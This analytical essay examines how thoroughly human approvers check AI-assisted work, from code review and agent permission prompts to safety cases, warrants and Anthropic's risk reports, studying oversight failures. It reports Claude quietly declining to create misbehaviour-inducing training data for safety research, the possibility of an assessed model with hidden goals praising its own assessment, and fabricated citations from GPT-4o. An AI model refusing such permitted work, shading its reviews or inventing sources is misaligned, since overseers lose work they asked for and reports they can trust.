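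They found 484,366 problems, and 22.7 percent of those they tracked had survived. Most of the problems are not dangerous, since about 89 percent were "code smells", meaning untidy code that is harder to maintain. That leaves roughly 52,000 possible errors and security weaknesses. A reviewer may have noticed an untidy line and let it go, and some commits may never have had a reviewer, so the survival rate doesn't measure how many problems reviewers missed. It also doesn't show that a person would have written better code.

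One of their examples shows how an error can pass review. In a test script for Intel's camera software librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant, which is normally good practice, but never defined the constant. The new line looked tidier than the old one, but the script failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. Dao and colleagues propose a triage tool that predicts how much discussion a change will need from features such as its size and file types, so that maintainers can approve simple changes with little review. With the tool, maintainers who look at only a fifth of all requests would find 69 percent of the most demanding ones. But the tool could easily classify a small change with a wrong name in it as simple.

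The best evidence against the worry that light review lets in AI-made bugs comes from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who found that AI-written pull requests were no more likely than human-written ones to introduce bugs, and possibly less likely. They searched for later commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in the message and traced the repaired lines back to the commits that introduced them. This method is crude. In an earlier test of the software they used, about six in ten of the commits it flagged had not introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had. Such errors tend to make two groups look alike. The method also cannot count bugs that nobody has fixed, and agents often did routine work such as updating documentation. Still, the comparison found no sign that light review has already filled projects with AI-made bugs, and anyone who claims it has needs to explain that result.

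Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also summarise related studies. Peralta and colleagues found that only 15.4 percent of merged AI-written pull requests needed human feedback or corrections before merging. Popescu and colleagues found that developers later rewrote or removed AI-written code more often than human-written code. These findings may mean that some of the checking happens after the merge.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Nearly all of the changes had already passed automatic tests for the problem they were meant to solve. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They earned an hourly wage, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

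The maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. Some objections were about style, but others were that the change broke other code or did not solve the problem. METR had told the maintainers that the changes passed the tests, so experts do not automatically defer to a favourable machine check, at least when they are paid to be thorough. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The AI systems also could not revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually can.

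METR needed the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. Either the maintainers were too strict, the projects' standards had risen, or the original reviewers had let through work that was not ready. On average the maintainers rated these changes as 90 percent of the way to acceptable, which suggests many were borderline. If experts disagree this often about changes that average 17 lines, one approver's signature on a long safety case is weak evidence of what another competent approver would decide.

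### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers also approve AI actions that never reach a pull request. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

Such an approval rate does not prove mindless clicking, though people often take it as proof. As the screening formula showed, a user who checked every command perfectly could produce the same rate if most commands were safe. Users may also control the agent in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often.

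Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 hired professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

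If the testers rejected harmless commands about 3 percent of the time, as real users do with commands in general, then after 50 requests they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose in the test environment. And Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. Even so, 14 percent is a very low detection rate for an obviously dangerous command, and the bias would have to be large for the true rate to be reassuring.

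The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and determines what the user will get, whereas permission requests interrupt the work dozens of times. Approvers may pay much more attention to one document that matters to them than to the fiftieth routine one. But users probably rejected many of the plans because they had changed their minds about what to build, and nobody planted errors in the plans, so the 39 percent does not show that users are good at finding mistakes.

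### How far code review resembles safety approval

A maintainer who merges code after a quick look may be making a sensible decision, because automatic tests have usually run already, users will report what breaks, and anyone with access can restore the old version in minutes. Approving a reactor's safety case that way would be reckless, because a claim about emergency cooling may not get a real test until there is an emergency. Safety approvers have better reasons to read carefully than most maintainers do, so they would probably be more careful than the instant merges and missing comments on GitHub suggest.

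People who approve safety cases would also work under clearer rules, because a safety case normally has an approver whose job is to decide on it. Most software projects make no promise that a person will read AI contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on such contributions in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. About three-quarters of those 118 required human involvement.

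But a code reviewer has an easier task than a safety approver. A typical change in these datasets is around 100 lines long, the reviewer often knows the surrounding code well, and a computer can confirm much of what the author claims. An approver cannot test a 200-page hazard analysis by running it. With the same effort, a safety approver would probably find a smaller share of the flaws than a code reviewer does. GitHub data cannot show whether safety approvers' stronger motives make up for this.

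The problems with measuring review apply more directly to safety cases. Suppose an approver spends two days asking an AI drafting tool to shorten one chapter, correct the references in another and add a diagram. The document system would record dozens of human comments over many hours, and an auditor could easily conclude that the approver had examined the argument in depth. Any audit of AI-written safety cases could usefully copy Duma's separation of instructions from other comments, and further separate comments that question a claim from those that only help get the document finished.

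Mistakes in code review also tend to come to light, which often isn't true of mistakes in safety approval. The missing constant in librealsense caused an error that a maintainer could see and fix, and if a project's reviewers miss many such errors, its maintainers will eventually notice. If the hospital's approver misses the shuttle's shared battery, the shuttle may run for years before the battery fails. The approver, the manufacturer and the AI tool would all build up a good record in that time, and no one would have a reason to review the next case differently.

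## Sign-off records from aviation, defence, courts, insurance and consulting

Flaws in approved safety cases often come to light because people have died. An official inquiry may then reconstruct who signed the document and what they had read before signing. The approvers in the two aviation inquiries below were reviewing work written by people, but like approvers of AI-written safety cases, they had to judge a system largely from what its author had written about it.

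### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a very hot air pipe. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the crew had flown the aircraft correctly, engineers had maintained it correctly, and the valve and the pipe had worked as designed. The danger came from where the designers had put them. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is supposed to find that kind of hazard.

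Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations shared the work. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team, the customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

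BAE left 40 percent of the hazards marked "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both groups. The review found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".

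Noticing that so many hazards were still open would have taken no special expertise, only a look at the reports. But a careful reader at a desk could still have missed other errors, because the safety case described an aircraft that differed from the real one:

| According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire started | The area had neither |
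| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout flights, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Anyone who accepted these statements made a commission error. The claim about fire suppression was especially harmful because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire. Earlier flights had also shown that fuel could escape from a valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back, but the safety case did not list this as a hazard.

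The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, were the people most likely to spot these mistakes. None of them had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. An AI tool that drafts from design documents would be prone to the same kind of error, and checking its draft against those documents would not expose it.

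### What each party assumed

According to the review, the work was poor because everyone involved thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and believed they were writing down something they already knew. But the fleet had already lost an aircraft after a fire that nobody could put out, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

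The parties also relied on each other. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, said that people assumed they could relax because the original manufacturer was writing the safety case, and that the safety system worked because it was so complex. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person without proper supervision, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. An outsider who saw that a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser were involved could reasonably have concluded that three organisations had checked the document.

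BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly, in a response reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. The review went further, concluding that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. It made that judgement with hindsight, and investigators who know where a fire started can easily see which hazard mattered. But signing a report without reading it would have been a failure even if XV230 had landed safely.

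In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority. He had also wanted the military to write its own safety cases, give crews and mechanics a major role, and call the documents "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The authority's manual still calls them safety cases. According to the manual, the authority found that they were all too often stores of evidence with no argument connecting the evidence to the claims. The authority commissioned research into the problem, which reported in 2016, seven years after the review.

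### What the regulator knew about the 737 MAX

The signatories of the Nimrod safety case could have read the reports, but some of the officials responsible for approving Boeing's 737 MAX never received the information they needed.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design in 2017. American law allows the FAA to delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who check compliance on the regulator's behalf while the company pays them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

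MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known. A panel of international aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently, partly because separate groups had received information about it in fragments.

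Deadlines made this worse. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that, according to a former FAA engineer, managers had pressed staff to delegate more and finish sooner. When technical staff ran out of time to review a document, managers sometimes signed it themselves or passed the review back to Boeing.

Delegation can be sensible because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than any regulator could. The FAA meant to keep the riskiest items for itself, but it had to rely on Boeing's descriptions to judge which items those were. Once the FAA had classed MCAS as a minor function, its staff had little reason to look at it again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI assistant sorts the sections of an application by how much review they need, and it could similarly leave staff with little reason to look again at the sections it ranks low.

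Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA more say over which of their employees may act on its behalf, and restricts delegating the approval of new kinds of critical feature. The law still allows delegation because the FAA does not have the staff to do all the work.

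### Three minutes for a search warrant

Inquiries such as those into the Nimrod and 737 MAX begin after a crash, so the approvals they examine are a biased sample. Nobody investigates a safety case that officials signed in an afternoon if the aircraft then flew safely for decades. These inquiries can show how an approval went wrong, but not whether it was hastier than usual. That requires a record of how approvers ordinarily work, made before anyone knows the outcome.

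An American police officer who wants to search a home or a phone usually has to submit a sworn statement, called an affidavit, to a judge. The judge issues a warrant if the affidavit shows probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. Utah's electronic warrant system records to the second when the judge first opens the application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications made to nearly 120 judges and magistrates between March 2017 and January 2020.

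Judges took a median of three minutes to review a warrant application, and they approved one in ten within a minute of opening it. They approved more than 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. An average adult reads about 238 words a minute, or roughly 700 words in three minutes. Judges probably read legal documents faster, and they can skip the standard passages that recur in every affidavit. Even so, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded from the documents' length and complexity that judges had skimmed, or not fully read, at least half of the warrants they approved.

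Judges may approve most warrant applications because most deserve it. Police officers learn what judges expect and have little reason to submit an application that will fail. The legal standard is also low. In two surveys, judges put the certainty needed for probable cause at about 45 and 50 percent on average. Some searches are urgent, such as testing a drunk driver's blood alcohol, which falls by the hour. Most of the applications that judges did not approve at first were resubmitted and approved, which suggests that some judges were asking for improvements and getting them.

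This reply defends the 98 percent approval rate well, since rubber-stamping cannot be identified from an approval rate alone, but it is less convincing about the three-minute review time. De Figueiredo and colleagues checked whether routine drink-driving cases, repeated text or resubmissions could explain the speed, and found that the pattern remained. They also found that some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than others in the same district, and that some took seven times as long over a review. Unless judges in the same district received very different applications, the outcome depended partly on which judge was on duty.

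The researchers also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors. They could not read the refused applications because the text was unavailable, so the study shows that judges missed flaws but not what share they caught.

A judge can also prevent bad searches without refusing any applications, if officers hold back weak ones because they expect a careful reading. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that the old procedure had a similar effect, because officers had to put time and energy into an application and answer the judge's questions. That gave them a reason to apply only when they were fairly sure of their case. Now they can apply from a phone. Reviews were already short under the old procedure. A 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues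 observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. If Tech Policy Press is right, the electronic system removed a check on the applicant's side without adding one on the judge's side. AI drafting could do the same to safety cases. A company that needs a year and a large team to argue that a reactor is safe has some reason to drop a hopeless design early, and it loses part of that reason if a draft takes a day.

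In 2020, police in Louisville shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. The judge who approved the warrant reportedly signed five in 12 minutes, or nearly two and a half minutes each. That is not far below Utah's median for warrants of all kinds in the warrant study, though Louisville's were for forced entry without warning and arguably needed more care than most. Still, an inquiry into that one death could easily have treated a speed close to normal as exceptional. Investigators also found that the police had lied under oath to get the warrant, and a slower reading of the same affidavit might not have exposed that.

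### Cigna's batches of denials

The judges at least started from a document that a person had written about one case, but at Cigna, an American health insurer, a computer prepared the decisions and doctors signed them in batches.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system Cigna used to review claims. PxDx compared the code for a patient's test or treatment with the code for the diagnosis, and flagged claims where the pair was not on a list of combinations Cigna would pay for. A company doctor then signed the denials, generally without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

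Nobody can evaluate a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the logged time here, unlike in Utah, is enough to rule out an individual review. The denials could still have been correct. If the list was right and the codes were accurate, the computer may have made the same decision as a doctor who had read the file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology with no AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody went without care because of it, since the review took place after treatment. These points are relevant to whether the system was reasonable, but none of them is a claim that a doctor considered each case. Patients who sued in California argued that their insurance plans and state law entitled them to a doctor's judgement. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

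An insurer could openly defend automatic denials as a rule that a machine applies and patients can challenge. A doctor's signature makes the denials harder to challenge, because it leads patients and regulators to think a doctor has reviewed the claim. Likewise, if nobody is going to read an AI-drafted safety case, it is safer to leave it unsigned, so that the next person knows it still needs checking.

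### False references in a Deloitte report

Deloitte, the consulting firm, used AI to help write an assurance document for the Australian government. The government paid it about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The employment department published the report in July 2025.

Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a colleague at his university, and he knew her field well enough to find the title implausible. The Australian Financial Review reported his findings in August. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The new version had 14 fewer references and omitted an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment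 of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the false references. A fabricated citation is one of the easiest commission errors to check, because the reader only has to look up the source. The department may have assumed that a large consulting firm had checked its own footnotes, and reviewers at Deloitte may have concentrated on the findings. References also looked like evidence of careful work when only people wrote reports, because inventing a plausible one took deliberate dishonesty, but a language model can produce a false one without anyone intending to deceive.

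The department may be right that the report's substance is sound, but the false references give readers some reason to doubt it. If nobody opened the sources, it is harder to trust that somebody checked the claims that were more difficult to verify. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the subject and had his own reasons for reading the report. Few safety cases have readers like that, especially when the company keeps the document confidential.

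### Causes that recur

The volume of work explains some of these failures. Cigna's doctors could not have read 300,000 files, and Utah's judges had other cases to hear. But the Nimrod signatories had only one aircraft type to consider, and they still did not read the reports. Giving approvers fewer documents therefore does not guarantee that they will read them carefully.

The former FAA engineer blamed deadlines directly. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, but BAE still rushed parts of the work, and little of that time went to checking it. The time it takes to write a document is a very poor guide to how long the approver gets to read it. If AI cuts drafting from months to days, an organisation could give the approver some of the saved time, but only if it decides to do so before managers shorten the schedule.

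Nearly all of these approvers had the problem of depending on the author for information. The FAA relied on Boeing's description of MCAS, and a judge deciding on a search warrant hears only the police's side, because warning the suspect would defeat the search. De Figueiredo and colleagues quote a remark from a 1970s study of Virginia magistrates that the police know the facts best and a trial will settle the merits, so the magistrate should generally issue the warrant. The Deloitte report is the exception, since anyone could have looked up its references. Giving approvers access to the sources therefore does not mean that they will open them.

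The Virginia remark also shows how divided responsibility can make light checking seem reasonable, because an approver can assume that someone else will catch mistakes later. That later check is often weak. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases, defendants got physical evidence thrown out in only 0.69 percent. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5 percent of patients to appeal. These low figures could mean that there were few mistakes to correct, or that few people had the time, money or knowledge to object. Judges seldom find out which, because nobody routinely tells them whether the searches they approved found anything.

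A log like Utah's would have exposed QinetiQ's failure immediately by recording that the adviser never opened the reports. Logging takes little effort and covers every approval, whether or not an inquiry follows. But an adviser who knew about the log could leave the file open without reading it, and even an honest reader might not have known that fuel from the valve could run back into the fuselage. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process and neglect the substance, and an audit of reading times alone would repeat that mistake.

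## How AI developers' own safety reports have been reviewed

Since 2025, Anthropic has published several of its safety reports and let others publish reviews of them, with an AI model among the reviewers. Outsiders can therefore sometimes see what an AI company's executives let through, but not how long they spent reading a report before approving it.

### What a risk report argues and who approves it

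Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. A risk report uses such evidence to argue how dangerous the company's models are, given the precautions in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, calls for a new risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

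A risk report resembles a safety case, but it describes the existing level of risk without arguing that the risk is below a level set in advance. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for choosing the name in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The lack of a target makes the document harder to check. Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "very low" and "low", and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that these words have a strict definition. A rating of "very low" is harder to disprove than a measurable claim, such as that a shuttle can stop within ten metres.

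Under the policy, Anthropic's own experts draft the report and ask colleagues to criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

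Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report omits information that readers would need to judge its conclusion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. AI would have to be able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff, or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that neither was true, so its policy did not require an outside review of that month's report. The Trust can also demand a review, but had not done so when the report came out.

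Anthropic does not appear to have published how much of these reports AI writes. The policy's statement that experts draft them does not rule out their using Claude. More is known about how AI helps produce the evidence. Claude models screen the training tasks, monitor how staff use other Claude models, and do some of the safety research. thezvi describes a case in which Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and the researchers noticed only three days later, when somebody read its notebook.

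The policy warns that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be able to tamper with evidence. An executive approving a risk report may therefore depend on AI-written material even if a person wrote the whole report.

### A survey of 16 employees

The 2025 pilot report concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of sabotaging the company's work in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, the evaluation organisation that ran the experiment with code maintainers, reviewed the report and accepted its conclusion, but both doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR reached a similar verdict, in sharper terms, on part of the first regular report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February.

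METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that AI is not about to take over scientific research. If it did, dangerous technologies could advance faster than anyone could control. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, as very low. Most of the company's tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy for it, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

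The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1 percent. The survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, which is not very low.

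Five of the 16 employees surveyed at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model's capabilities on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in conversation. Anthropic did not contact employees whose answers implied less risk, so the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers, with one heading referring to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

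Anthropic then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." This was inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, according to the summary of METR's original review (METR, 2026). The error changes the result by only one person, but readers of the report could not have found it because the follow-up conversations were private. METR found it because Anthropic answered its questions about those conversations.

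METR rated the report's reasoning separately from its claims:

| Claim in the February report | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

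METR was not convinced by the second claim, which connects the other two. AI could run all the experiments and write all the code while people still chose the research direction. That would not count as full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously.

METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Whoever approved the report in February did not have the evidence from those months. METR's agreement therefore shows that the conclusion was probably right, but not that anyone had good grounds to approve it in February. The company has not published its internal review of the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the executives knew about the weaknesses and accepted them.

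METR started its review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished version on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. It also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. This is far more scrutiny than the search warrants or the Nimrod safety case received. But by 7 April some customers had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. If outside review takes two months and new models arrive faster than that, the reviewer will keep reporting on models that are no longer the company's latest.

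### Slips in one direction, and the veto

METR also noticed that the February report had dropped the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the survey question, which made the result sound slightly stronger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview contained a similar slip. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system.

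Including the survey statement, there were three corrections, and in each case the original wording had made the safety argument look better than it was. This is what one would expect from Leveson's warning about confirmation bias. But three cases are few, and reviewers probably look harder for overstatements than for places where a company has understated its own safety.

Because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication. Anthropic could have removed sensitive information or blocked the review altogether, but it did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. This discourages a veto, but it does less to stop reviewers from softening their wording because they want to publish. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

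Anthropic kept its veto for the next review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work on the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. They write that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during its review of their text. But a reviewer with only the report could not have discovered the missing survey answer.

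Outside evaluators' access may improve. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The aim is to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what its evaluators know.

### Claude reviews a report about Claude

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about two pages to "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The assessment covers misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions, in settings where it could do great harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the review took 24 minutes. Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted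 or redacted too much of what the company knew.

Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
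- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although the company could have published a less specific version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. It said the first two would have deserved fuller treatment if there had been more time, but it published the report without expanding on them.

Anthropic was at least partly responsible for the shortage of time. Its policy allows no more than 30 days between the last date a report covers and its publication. This report covered events up to 15 July and was published on 14 August, exactly 30 days later. Anthropic could have chosen a later cutoff date and used the extra weeks to revise. A fixed limit keeps reports from being out of date when they are published, but here it left the approvers no time to fix a draft they agreed was incomplete.

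The approvers had commissioned a check that found flaws, so they were not simply rubber-stamping. They resemble an approver who signs even after an assessor tells them about the shuttle's shared battery. Publishing the criticisms is much better than hiding them, because readers then know which parts to trust less. Readers still can't judge the redacted incident, because only the company can describe it.

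Claude's criticisms are better evidence than its praise. Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment. If it had hidden goals, it would have a motive to call the section faithful, so its praise is least reliable in the situation the section is meant to rule out. Staff don't have to trust the model's criticisms, because they can check whether a mechanism failed.

The 24 minutes are weak evidence of how thorough the review was, since a language model reads much faster than a person. The number of flaws it would miss matters more, but no published test of this review appears to have measured that. Its three criticisms omit at least one possible flaw. Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, while maintaining that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". But one of the section's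 eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". As thezvi points out, that claim alone makes the overall risk at least "low". Anthropic may have had only accidental misalignment in mind, but an approver could have raised the question from the report alone.

### The filters that the February report overlooked

The same August report disclosed a much larger oversight. Anthropic uses AI filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were not running on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, which nobody was logging for review.

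The February report came out while this gap was open. It rated the risk as very low and, in Anthropic's later words, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August the company raised its rating of the February risk to "low".

This omission is like that of the shuttle's battery. An approver could have checked every sentence about the filters against the records of the company's public products and found nothing wrong. The outside review would not have helped, because METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. To find the omission, the approver would have needed a complete list of the ways people could reach the models, or a conversation with the staff who ran the contractor platforms. In the Nimrod case, too, the people who knew how the aircraft really operated had no part in the safety case.

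As far as anyone has said, people wrote the February report, so omissions like this can happen without AI. But a drafting tool that used an approved report as its template would have copied the omission into the next report, and the approval would have made the template look reliable.

### What 92 transcripts can show

Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it had to find out whether anyone had exploited it. Staff could not read all 133 million exchanges, so the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Staff then read some of those transcripts. The table uses The Next Web's figures.

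| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming (people paid to provoke bad behaviour) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

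The conclusion is well supported for the 62 transcripts, since staff read all of them. It is weaker for red-teaming, because finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with as many as 34 of the 378 being real misuse. Red-teaming deserves a closer look because a red-teamer's ordinary work resembles misuse, and Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors who hired the contractors had weak vetting.

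The conclusion about the exchanges that the model did not flag depends entirely on the model. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi mentions anyone checking a sample of them, though a sample would have been easy to take. If a share r of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful ones in a random sample of n is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n. If the company checked 300 exchanges and found none harmful, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the unflagged exchanges were harmful.

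But 1 percent of 133 million exchanges is 1.33 million. As with audits of drafts, ruling out a very low rate takes a very large sample. To rule out 1,000 or more harmful exchanges, staff would have to read about 400,000 and find no harmful ones.

Testing the model on known cases takes much less work. Suppose the company mixed 300 realistic harmful conversations into the data and Sonnet 5 flagged all of them. By the same formula, the model would probably miss fewer than 1 percent of similar conversations, so a single real case would have about a 99 percent chance of reaching the staff. The staff would learn far less from reading 300 random exchanges. However, the result may not apply to real cases, because someone with a real plot may not write like the people who made up the test conversations.

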